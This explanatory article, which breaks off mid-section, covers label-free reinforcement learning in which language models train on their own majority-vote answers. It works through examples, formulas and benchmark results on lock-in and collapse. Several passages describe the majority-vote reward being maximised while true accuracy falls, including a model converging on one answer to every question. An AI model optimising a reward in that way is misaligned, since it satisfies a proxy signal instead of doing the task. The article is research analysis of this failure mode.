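# When training on majority answers makes a language model's mistakes permanent

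## How a model learns from its own majority answer

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a language model on questions without using their correct answers. The model answers each question many times, a program counts the final answers, and training makes the most frequent answer more likely. Researchers have tried it mostly on mathematics problems, where the final answer is a number or short expression that a program can easily check for a match. In 2025 several groups reported that it could raise a model's accuracy almost as much as training with an answer key. One of those groups, and others since, also found training runs in which accuracy rose and then fell sharply. On some questions the model ended up giving the same wrong answer every time.

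The method is a variant of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce a different response on every attempt. Reinforcement learning scores a batch of these responses and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the case where a program checks each response and gives a fixed positive reward if it is verifiably correct and zero if not. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the response with the known answer. For code, it usually runs prepared tests.

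### Why answer keys run short

A program can easily check a model's output, but someone has to write the correct answer or test it checks against. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that every new task needs its own answer or test, which experts charge a lot to produce. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) add in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable answers become hard to get at all as models reach or pass human experts in a specialised field. Questions without answers, however, are plentiful.

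Using a vote in place of an answer key comes from a technique that involves no training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 responses to each question and returned the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% with this method, up from 56.5% with a single response built from the most probable token at each step. They hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. That seems to hold often enough to be useful, but it doesn't hold on every question, since the vote was still wrong on about a quarter of GSM8K.

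When voting happens only at inference (when the finished model is in use), a wrong majority produces one wrong answer and leaves the model unchanged. A second vote on the same question would draw on the same probabilities. When the vote supplies the reward for training, each vote changes the probabilities that the next one draws on, so a wrong majority affects every later vote on that question.

### The training loop

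Two groups used the majority vote as a reward at about the same time: Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* Their procedures follow the same steps, with small differences.

1. Take a batch of questions and sample a group of rollouts for each. A rollout is one complete response, with its reasoning and its final answer. Shafayat and colleagues normally used 16 questions with 32 rollouts each.
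2. Extract the final answer from each rollout. Some rollouts contain no readable answer. Shafayat and colleagues leave these out of the vote, and drop the question if no rollout has one.
3. Count the answers. The most frequent becomes the pseudo-label, the answer that training treats as correct.
4. Give each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer equals the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. This is the majority-vote reward.
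5. Update the model's parameters with these rewards, then return to the first step with the updated model.

The majority answer is the one with more votes than any other, even if it has less than half of them. Five rollouts out of 32 can be enough. The majority share is the fraction of rollouts that give this answer.

The loop never uses the correct answer. Training with an answer key would differ only in the third step, where the key would replace the count, so most existing training algorithms can use the majority-vote reward without changes. Zuo and colleagues sample 64 rollouts for the vote but train on only 32 of them to save computation. They also run the loop on a benchmark's questions and then measure accuracy on those same questions, a practice called test-time training. This would be cheating if the training used an answer key. Since it doesn't, this is a legitimate way to adapt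 a model to those questions, though the measured accuracy is weaker evidence of how the model would do on new ones.

The quantity that drives the update is the advantage, which is a rollout's reward minus the mean reward of its group:

A = r − r̄

A positive advantage makes a rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, in proportion to the advantage's size. If all the rollouts agree, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Two algorithms recur in the experiments. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward. Either change multiplies all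 the advantages for a question by the same positive number, so it doesn't affect which rollouts become more probable and which become less probable.

### Eight rollouts, worked through

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15. Of eight rollouts, four end in 12, three in 15 and one in 9. The most common answer, 12, becomes the pseudo-label, and the mean reward is 4/8, or 0.5. With an answer key, only the three rollouts ending in 15 would earn a reward, and the mean would be 3/8, or 0.375.

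| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage under the vote | Advantage under the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 4 | +0.5 | −0.375 |
| 15 (right) | 3 | −0.5 | +0.625 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.375 |

Only the rollout that ended in 9 gets the same reward the answer key would have given it, so the reward accuracy is one in eight. Reward accuracy can be far higher, even with a wrong pseudo-label, if the wrong answers are spread across many different values.

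*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the update for a simplified model that keeps a separate score, or logit, for each possible answer. Each score changes in proportion to the answer's share of the rollouts times its advantage. Here that product is +0.25 for 12, −0.1875 for 15 and −0.0625 for 9. The update lowers the score of the right answer, 15, three times as much as the score of 9, because three times as many rollouts gave 15.

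To show the effect on the next vote, we assume that the starting probabilities equal the vote shares and that the scores change by exactly these amounts. Real training takes much smaller steps, but a large one makes the change in probabilities easier to see.

| Final answer | Probability at the start | After one step on the vote | After one step on the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 50% | 60% | 41% |
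| 15 (right) | 37.5% | 29% | 47% |
| 9 (wrong) | 12.5% | 11% | 12% |

One training step with the answer key makes 15 the model's most common answer. If the model trains on its majority vote instead, one step widens 12's lead over 15, and a second step, with votes in the new proportions, would raise 12 to about 69%, compared with 22% for 15.

The outcome depends partly on luck. The population majority, which is the answer the model would give most often over unlimited samples, is 12 from the beginning, but a vote of eight samples can come out differently. At the starting probabilities, the right answer, 15, wins such a vote about 34% of the time if a coin toss settles ties, and training then pushes the model towards it. After one training step on the wrong answer, that chance falls to about 17%, and each further loss makes recovery less likely. He and colleagues call this a "rich-get-richer"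 dynamic. They call its effect sharpening, meaning that training raises the probability of whatever the model already prefers, right or wrong.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the sizes of the advantages change as agreement grows. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that under a majority-vote reward, as the majority share approaches one, the advantages of the agreeing rollouts shrink towards zero while the penalty on each dissenting rollout grows without limit. In the example, when four of the eight rollouts vote for the majority answer, the normalised advantages are +1 for those four and −1 for the others. When seven do, the advantages are about +0.38 for each of the seven and −2.65 for the remaining one, even if it is the only correct response left.

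Unlike the example, which keeps separate scores for each question, a real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so an update for one changes its responses to the others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. They also studied 76 questions with a wrong majority answer in the first training batch of a four-billion-parameter model. They estimated that the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of these questions, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label.

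The arithmetic is still correct, but this limits where it applies. The example represents a question trained alone, or in a small set that training revisits repeatedly, reasonably well, but it poorly represents a question that appears once in a large, varied batch. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail when training revisits the same questions until the errors accumulate, or when many questions share the same kind of error.

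### Two ways to fail

If training continued in this example, 12 would eventually crowd out the other answers. Lock-in is the point after which one answer to a question dominates and further training does not displace it. Hwang and colleagues set this point at an answer probability of 0.95. The threshold is a convention, but a sensible one, because even if one other answer held all of the remaining 5%, it would win a vote among eight sampled answers only about once in 5,000 tries. Most groups would be unanimous or nearly so, and a unanimous group produces no update.

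Lock-in happens separately for each question, and it is harmless or even desirable when the answer is right. A model can also lock in wrong answers to many questions and still improve overall. For example, if a single response to each of ten questions has a 50% chance of being correct, the model's pass@1, which is the average of these chances, is 50%. If six questions then lock in on the right answer and four on a wrong one, pass@1 rises to 60%, although the model now always fails four questions that it used to get right half the time. Shafayat and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a model on the 30 problems of a single contest year. By the end, the model had settled on one answer to nearly every problem, and its accuracy held up.

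In a collapse, the model's true accuracy falls sharply across questions while the majority-vote reward stays high or rises. The majority answer doesn't have to be wrong on each question at the start, so the model can also start getting questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. Shafayat and colleagues explain that the reward permits collapse because a model that gave the same final answer to every question would always agree with itself and receive the maximum reward. In their longer runs on a large training set, they found outputs that came close to a single repeated answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by theoretical analysis, in which feedback on the final answers, acting through shared parameters, drives the model towards one answer for all inputs.

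The majority-vote reward rises whether the model locks in a correct answer or a wrong one, and average accuracy can hide the cases where it locks in a wrong one. An experimenter without correct answers to compare with would see the model's answers agree more often, but could not tell from that alone whether the model was getting better.

### The benchmarks

Most of the experiments draw on a handful of question sets.

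- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems from the larger MATH collection, graded from level 1 (easiest) to level 5.
- AMC is a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, a series of contests for school students.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is the harder contest for students who do well in the AMC. It has 30 problems a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
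- DAPO is a training set of 17,398 contest problems, mostly from the Art of Problem Solving website.
- MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, with up to ten options per question.

Zuo and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, before any label-free training. Its pass@1 was 46.7% on MATH-500, 35.6% on AMC and 12.9% on AIME 2024, which gives a sense of how hard each benchmark is. The model at this stage is called the base model, and experiments measure gains and losses against it. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, and small differences on that benchmark deserve little weight.

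## AIME 2024: gains despite wrong majority labels

Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), a method from Zuo and colleagues, became known for its result on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Training on those problems by majority vote raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 from 12.9% to 40.2%, or from about four problems to about twelve. But at the start of training the majority answer was correct on only 37% of the problems, so training rewarded a mistake on most of them. Much of the research since then tries to explain how models can improve despite wrong labels, and how long such gains last.

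### The experiment

Zuo and colleagues made 80 training passes over the 30 problems. For each problem, they used 64 rollouts for the majority vote and 32 of those for the update. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its choices over possible next tokens, and this fairly high setting produced varied answers.

The result doesn't seem to come from one lucky run. Zuo and colleagues repeated the training three times with an early version of their code and scored one response per problem, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. Two runs solved 13 problems and the third solved 14, while the base model solved 5.

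They also trained other models, separately on each benchmark. On the same single-response measure, the scores before and after training were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.0% → 20.0% | 32.5% → 53.0% | 33.0% → 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7% → 43.3% | 38.6% → 67.5% | 50.6% → 84.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.3% → 3.3% | 19.3% → 32.5% | 47.8% → 61.8% |

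The two models that gained nothing on AIME improved a good deal on the easier sets. Outside mathematics, however, the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Two comparisons made the mathematics results more convincing. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 7B model on MATH-500 with the answer key, its accuracy followed nearly the same curve as when they trained it on majority answers. Training on one mathematics benchmark also raised the model's scores on the others, which memorising answers to the training problems could not have done.

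### The "lucky hit"

Zuo and colleagues explain the AIME result by pointing out that a wrong label can still produce a correct reward, which they call a "lucky hit". In the earlier example of eight rollouts, the majority answer, 12, was wrong, but the rollout that ended in 9 was also wrong, so its reward of 0 was correct.

A simple rule gives the number of lucky hits. Let w be the share of rollouts that give the wrong winning answer and c the share that give the correct one. The winners receive 1 and should receive 0. The correct rollouts receive 0 and should receive 1. Every other rollout receives 0, as it should. So when the label is wrong:

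reward accuracy = 1 − w − c

For the earlier example, this gives a reward accuracy of 1 − 4/8 − 3/8, or one in eight. In a more scattered set of eight rollouts, two might end in 12, one in the correct answer, 15, and the other five in five different wrong answers. The label would still be 12, but reward accuracy would rise to 1 − 2/8 − 1/8, or five in eight.

The base model's answers on AIME were scattered in this way. The most frequent answer made up 16.6% of the rollouts on average, and reward accuracy started at 92%. Since a correct label makes every reward correct, the 8% of rewards that were wrong must all come from the 63% of problems with a wrong label. On those problems, the wrong majority answer and the correct answer together made up about 13% of the rollouts (0.08 divided by 0.63), or roughly eight of 64. A rough guess, based on the 16.6% majority share and the 12.9% base accuracy,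 is that six of those eight gave the wrong majority answer and two gave the correct one, while the other 56 were spread across other wrong answers. The split is approximate because Zuo and colleagues measured the 12.9% under different sampling settings.

*TR-ICRL* (2026) reports the same effect in a method that puts the rewards in the model's prompt instead of updating its parameters. On AIME 2024, the majority label was right 16.56% of the time and the reward 71.71%. On AIME 2025, the figures were 20.00% and 73.33%. If the rule applies there too, the wrong majority answer and the correct answer together made up about a third of the rollouts on mislabelled problems. More concentrated votes would explain why reward accuracy was lower than in TTRL.

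### Why accurate rewards do not rescue the question

High reward accuracy is easy to get when a model is usually wrong. The base model was right only about 13% of the time on AIME 2024, so a program that gave every rollout a reward of 0 would have agreed with the answer key about 87% of the time. The model would have learned nothing from it, because identical rewards produce no advantage. On a mislabelled question, this program is more accurate than the vote, scoring 1 − c instead of 1 − w − c. The vote's higher overall accuracy, 92%, therefore comes entirely from the questions it labelled correctly.

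Nor do the lucky hits help the correct answer on the mislabelled question itself. In the simplified update from Hwang and colleagues, the wrong winner's score rises by w(1 − w) and the correct answer's score falls by cw. The winner's lead over the correct answer therefore grows by:

w(1 − w + c)

This is positive unless the vote is unanimous, in which case nothing changes. The lead grows by 0.44 in the clustered example and by half as much, 0.22, in the scattered one. One large step on the scattered vote raises 12 from 25% to about 29% and lowers 15 from 12.5% to just under 12%. The five other wrong answers lose probability, as they should, but all of it goes to 12.

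The model could still get a correct label for the question if the correct answer won the next vote. If the true shares match the estimate above, about 9% for the wrong winner and 3% for the correct answer, the correct answer would beat the wrong one in about one of every eleven 64-answer votes, with ties settled by a coin toss. The real chance may be higher, because luck usually accounts for part of the winner's lead in a finite vote. But a third answer can also overtake both, and Hwang and colleagues prove that in their model, the most likely answer gains on all the others on average. Changes in the winning answer can correct the labels for some questions, but they are a poor explanation for a model tripling its score.

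Most of the AIME gain seems to have come from the model giving correct majority answers more often, which is a more ordinary explanation. If the model had settled on its first majority answer to every problem, right or wrong, pass@1 would have ended at 37%. It actually reached 40.2%, about one problem more. The match is loose, since label accuracy moved between roughly 20% and 50% during training. The wrong labels could do little harm to the average because the model almost never solved those problems anyway.

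The MATH-500 result is harder to explain by sharpening alone. The base model's majority vote over 64 samples was right on 66.4% of the problems, and sharpening could not raise pass@1 above that. Wilson and colleagues point out that the trained model's pass@1 exceeded this figure and that its own majority vote reached 85.2%. On some problems, the majority answer must have changed from wrong to correct.

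### Errors that cancel across questions

Wilson and colleagues argue that this help comes from the other questions in the batch. Each question pushes the shared parameters in some direction, and a wrong label adds an error to that push: the difference between the update from the vote and the update from the answer key. What matters is whether the errors from different questions point the same way. For B pushes of typical size s, the size of their sum follows from

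size² = B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average cosine between pairs, a measure of shared direction that is 1 for parallel pushes and 0 for unrelated ones. If ρ is zero, the sum grows only with the square root of B. If ρ is positive, the sum eventually grows in proportion to B, and this growth takes over at a batch size of about 1/ρ. A large enough batch therefore drowns out errors that have no common direction, however many labels are wrong.

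They measured these directions in Qwen3-4B-Base, a general model from Alibaba. The answer-key updates shared a weak but consistent direction, with a ρ of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.0066 on those with a wrong one. The errors had almost nothing in common, with a ρ of 0.0004 or less, about what random rewards produced.

A second experiment, on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, shows that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Wilson and colleagues took rewards from the answer key and flipped some of them. Flipping 30% at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. They then applied one rule to every question, flipping the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. With 20% flipped this way, the cosine with the true update fell to 0.29, and with about 30% it fell to −0.13, so the model would have moved slightly away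 from the right answers.

The effect also appears on problems outside the training set. Before training, the 4B model had a wrong majority on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, 13 of the 66 had a correct majority, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only three of the 68 initially correct majorities became wrong. The model never trained on these problems, so their own majority answers could not have caused the corrections.

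This is good evidence that training on some questions can improve a model's answers to others, but majority answers are still a worse training signal than an answer key. On all of MATH-500, 20 steps of training on majority answers raised the accuracy of a single response by 23.7 percentage points, close to the 26.2 points from training on the answer key. However, the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 samples rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 with the key. Most of the gain from training on majority answers came from the model giving its existing majority answer more often.

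The argument also fits AIME 2024 rather poorly. Wilson and colleagues estimated that, in three models, the shared direction overtook the question-specific part only at batches of 37 to 66 questions. AIME 2024 has 30, so even a batch containing the whole exam would be too small if Qwen2.5-Math-7B behaves similarly. TTRL also went through those 30 problems 80 times, whereas Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps of 256 questions from a pool of 29,000 and had no need to repeat any. Even in their setup, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would over the nine steps they examined, and repeating questions could only make this worse.

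For small sets, then, it seems safest to expect both effects. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC problems. After training, the model solved some problems that its initial majority had got wrong, possibly because related problems share lines of reasoning. On others, it failed to recover a solution that its initial majority had found, or got worse. The paper attributes this to repeated rewards for a wrong population majority.

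### When TTRL fails

Zuo and colleagues wrote that their method can fail because the model knows too little about the task or because the training settings are wrong. To test the effect of difficulty, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500.

| MATH-500 level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
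| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 → 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 → 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 → 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 → 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 → 985 |

On MATH-500, the gain shrinks from about 45 points on the easiest problems to about 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the base model lacked the prior knowledge to learn from the harder questions, and they suspect that this also explains the two flat AIME scores. The AIME evidence is weak because it rests on one response to each of 30 problems, but the trend across the MATH-500 levels is clear.

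The first column of scores suggests another explanation for the gains. Before training, the model did worse on the easiest problems than on those of medium difficulty, which is hard to explain by a lack of knowledge. Its responses to the easiest problems were also the longest, and training shortened them by almost three quarters. A likely reason is that the base model often rambled without giving a readable final answer. Majority-vote training would correct this even with a wrong label, because a response without a readable answer can never match the majority.

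Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection to a group of popular papers on reinforcement learning. They compared the reported scores of the untrained models with official and standardised evaluations, and found that most of the papers had understated the starting point. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could then have produced much of the reported gain without any training. One of the papers they examined, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and reported these gains on MATH-500:

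| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 28.8 |
| Majority vote | 26.5 |
| Deliberately incorrect labels | 24.6 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 |

If random rewards give this model 21 points, its improvement under a majority vote is weak evidence about the quality of the labels. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also raises the possibility that Qwen2.5 models saw problems from MATH-500, AMC and AIME during their original training, which would make the right answers easier to bring out. However, TTRL also raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 14 points on MATH-500. According to *Spurious Rewards*, meaningless rewards often fail to help Llama models, so the vote probably did carry useful information there. For the Qwen mathematics models, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

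The other failures came from the training settings. Zuo and colleagues show runs on AIME 2024 with a poorly chosen temperature or batch size in which entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, stayed high throughout. They recommend making more passes over small, difficult sets and using a temperature of 1.0 rather than 0.6 so that the model explores more answers. The failed runs never settled on answers, which is nearly the opposite of lock-in. More passes may well fix that problem, but they also give the model more chances to lock in a wrong majority answer.

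Zuo and colleagues judged success by average accuracy. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later tracked individual problems and found that those whose answers went from right to wrong outnumbered those the model had truly learned.

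## AIME 2025: a small model driven to zero accuracy

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began with a correct majority answer on about a third of the problems, and its accuracy tripled. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Haoyu Wang and colleagues also trained a weaker model, the small general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where it had almost no correct majority answers. By the end, nearly all its responses to a problem agreed, and none were correct.

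### The run

Before training, about eight of the model's 960 responses (0.8%) were correct, with 32 responses per problem. Haoyu Wang and colleagues then trained it for 240 passes over the exam, with 32 rollouts per problem. Label accuracy stayed close to zero throughout. The majority share rose steadily towards one, while the model's accuracy eventually fell to zero. Wang and colleagues do not say which of their four training methods produced these curves, but all four (plain majority voting, their own modified version, and two other label-free methods) failed with this model on this exam.

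They call the result a collapse, although the model had almost no accuracy to lose. Lock-in on a wrong answer to nearly every problem seems a better description. But the curves don't show whether that happened or the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem, because they would look much the same either way.

The same majority-vote training helped stronger models. The table gives accuracy before and after:

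| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8% → collapsed | 2.9% → 3.3% | 22.0% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4% → 3.3% | 6.9% → 16.7% | 34.3% → 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1% → 17.4% | 12.2% → 20.0% | 43.1% → 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0% → 15.2% | 11.1% → 19.1% | 46.8% → 53.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3% → collapsed | 7.4% → 13.3% | 18.5% → 29.9% |

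Five of the eight final AIME scores correspond to a whole number of problems. For example, 3.3% is one problem out of 30 and 20.0% is six. With 32 responses per problem, only 31 of the 961 possible scores are whole numbers of problems, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. These models had probably settled on a fixed answer to almost every problem. If so, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up always answering one AIME 2025 problem correctly and giving a fixed wrong answer to each of the other 29, even though its average accuracy rose.

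### A wrong majority or an unlucky vote

A vote can produce a wrong label for two reasons. The population majority may be wrong, or it may be right and lose a particular vote by chance. Haoyu Wang and colleagues separate the two in a simplified case with only two possible answers and an odd number of rollouts, m. Let ρ be the chance that a single rollout is correct. Let B be 1 if the population majority is wrong (ρ below ½) and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that the vote differs from the population majority. The chance of a wrong label is then:

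U = B + (1 − 2B)V

If the population majority is right, U equals V, and only bad luck can produce a wrong label. If it is wrong, U equals 1 − V, and only good luck can produce a right one. Luck becomes rarer as the number of rollouts grows, because:

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

B doesn't depend on m, so across a set of questions, more rollouts bring the share of wrong labels closer to the share of questions with a wrong population majority, but not below it.

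Suppose the model has a 0.4 chance of being right. A vote of three rollouts is right if two or three of them are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 0.352. Larger votes do worse:

| Rollouts | Vote is right when ρ = 0.4 | Vote is right when ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% |

The bound is rather loose here. For 65 rollouts it guarantees only that V is below 27%, when the true figure is 5%. But it does fall as the number of rollouts grows, as V does, and it applies equally to both columns. More rollouts make the majority answer more certain to win, whether it is right or wrong.

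In a set with equal numbers of these two kinds of question, label accuracy would be 50% for any number of rollouts, but more rollouts would concentrate the mistakes on the questions with a wrong majority. With three rollouts, such a question would still get the correct label about one time in three, so some updates would push the model towards the right answer. With 65, about 19 in 20 updates on that question would push it towards a wrong one.

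The formulas describe a single vote, but training changes ρ after each one. If wrong labels lower ρ from 0.4 to 0.3, the chance that a majority vote over 65 answers is right drops from 5% to less than 0.05%.

Haoyu Wang and colleagues also compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per problem when training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC. With more rollouts, label accuracy varied less from step to step and the model's accuracy improved more steadily. This supports what the formula implies about luck. But the comparison doesn't separate out the problems where the majority answer was wrong, so it is only weak evidence about what happens on them.

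### More than two answers

An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so the result also depends on how the model's errors are spread among them.

If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, the correct answer wins a vote among 64 rollouts about 98% of the time. If the model instead gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and many rare answers share the remaining 30%, the correct answer wins only about 17% of the time. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but majority-vote training would usually reinforce the correct answer in the first case and the common wrong answer in the second.

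The exponential bound carries over if we replace the distance from one half with the gap between two answers. If one answer is more probable than another by Δ, the chance that it fails to get more votes than the other in m rollouts is at most exp(−mΔ²/2). Halving Δ therefore requires four times as many rollouts for the same bound.

Correct answers can also split the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points to Minerva, a set of physics-based mathematics problems, where models may round a correct result differently or write it in different but equivalent forms. If the program counts these as separate answers, a wrong answer with only one common form can get more votes than any of them.

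### Weak winners

When a model's answers are widely scattered, the winner may have very few votes. Yan and colleagues argue that GRPO makes this situation worse. If f is the winner's share of the rollouts, each rollout that gave the winning answer has an advantage of:

√((1 − f)/f)

This is 1 when the winning answer has half the votes, but about 3.9 when it has four out of 64. So a few rollouts that happen to agree on a wrong answer can each have a large effect on the update.

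Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hi-TTRL*, observed this while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC problems from 2023. They sorted the groups of rollouts by majority share. Groups with a share below a quarter had the largest advantages, the lowest accuracy and the highest rate of rewarded mistakes. These groups were common early in training and became less common later.

The size of each advantage somewhat overstates the danger of a weak winner, because few rollouts receive it. The total push towards an answer is its share of the votes, f, times its advantage. This equals √(f(1 − f)), which is 0.24 for four votes out of 64 and 0.5 for half the votes, so the weak winner gets about half as strong a push as a wrong answer with half the votes. GRPO does amplify weak winners, since without its division by the standard deviation the push would be less than a quarter as strong.

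Accuracy doesn't necessarily fall to zero when a model's answers are scattered. When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 by majority vote, its pass@1 rose from 1.9% to 2.6% with 32 rollouts in each vote, and to 3.9% with 64. On AMC, it rose from 23.2% to 39.4% with 32 rollouts. The larger vote may have helped on AIME, but the difference is less than half a problem, and the runs with 64 rollouts per vote also used twice as many rollouts in each update.

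### Why votes cannot expose a wrong majority

Suppose 58 of 64 rollouts give the answer 12. A model with a 90% chance of answering 12 would produce such a vote just as often whether 12 was right or wrong, because the correct answer doesn't affect the sampling. With more rollouts, we could estimate the 90% more precisely, but we still couldn't tell whether 12 is correct. Haoyu Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that, in general, nobody can identify a wrong population majority without outside evidence.

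In the AIME 2025 run, the majority share approached one while almost every label was wrong. Large majorities were more reliable on AMC, where Xu and colleagues found that groups with a majority share of at least three quarters had high accuracy and almost no rewarded mistakes. But they needed the answer key to find this out, and the pattern may not hold for another model or a harder exam.

A model's uncertainty while it writes a response might also help to identify some mistakes, since the vote count doesn't capture it. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-3B's next-token choices before training. On AIME 2024 it averaged 0.208 in correct responses and 0.288 in incorrect ones, and on MATH-500 it averaged 0.245 and 0.272. These averages cover all responses, so they don't show that entropy is also higher when most rollouts share the same confident mistake. Checking how far to trust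 it would again require questions with known answers.

### How often the majority is wrong

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B include votes of 16 responses from the untrained model:

| Benchmark | Single response right, before training | Vote right, before training | Vote wrong, before training | Single response right, after majority-vote training |
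|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 73.0% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 48.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 80.8% | 15.8% |

*Beyond Majority Voting* also reports that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks, though a minority answer can still win the vote if it is the most common one.

The last column also shows how closely the outcome of training can follow the initial votes. On AMC, the trained model's accuracy was almost the same as that of the untrained model's vote. On AIME, it stayed somewhat below the vote, which could mean that the model hadn't fully settled on its majority answers or had lost some of the correct ones. On MATH-500, it ended eight points above the vote, and the larger model that Zuo and colleagues trained also exceeded its own initial vote.

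### What makes a question too hard

In majority voting, a question's difficulty depends on how the model's chance of answering correctly compares with its chance of making its most common error. A 5% chance of answering correctly can be enough if every wrong answer is less likely than that, though it may take many votes for the correct answer to win reliably, but a 45% chance is too low if the model makes one particular mistake 50% of the time.

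This helps explain why models with similar starting scores can finish with different ones. In *CoRE* (2026), majority-vote training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 1.1% to 7.8% on AIME problems, and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct from 0.7% to 2.2%. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME 2025. The comparison is rough because the scores varied a lot between runs and a low starting score can also reflect badly formatted answers.

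A much higher starting accuracy doesn't guarantee success either, especially when there are few possible answers and wrong answers are more likely to match. Liao and colleagues tried majority-vote training on logic puzzles with two characters, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. Each puzzle has only four possible answers, and accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.6%.

Haoyu Wang and colleagues report a far larger fall on the 1,351 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, while the 7B version improved from 72.4% to 76.1%. Wrong initial majorities are unlikely to explain all of the small model's loss, because a model's majority answer is usually at least as accurate as a single response. The final score is close to what a model would get by always choosing the same letter from the ten options, so this looks more like a collapse across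 questions than separate lock-ins.

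## Training on one problem at a time

When a model trains on a whole exam, its answer to one problem can change because of the votes on that problem or because of updates for the others. To separate the two influences, He and colleagues trained a model on a single problem at a time. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a model trained this way ends up always giving the answer that had the majority at the start. In their experiments, the model did settle on that answer for most problems, but a few wrong answers became right.

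### How far one step can go

Their analysis starts from a common form of reinforcement learning that adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Training maximises:

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

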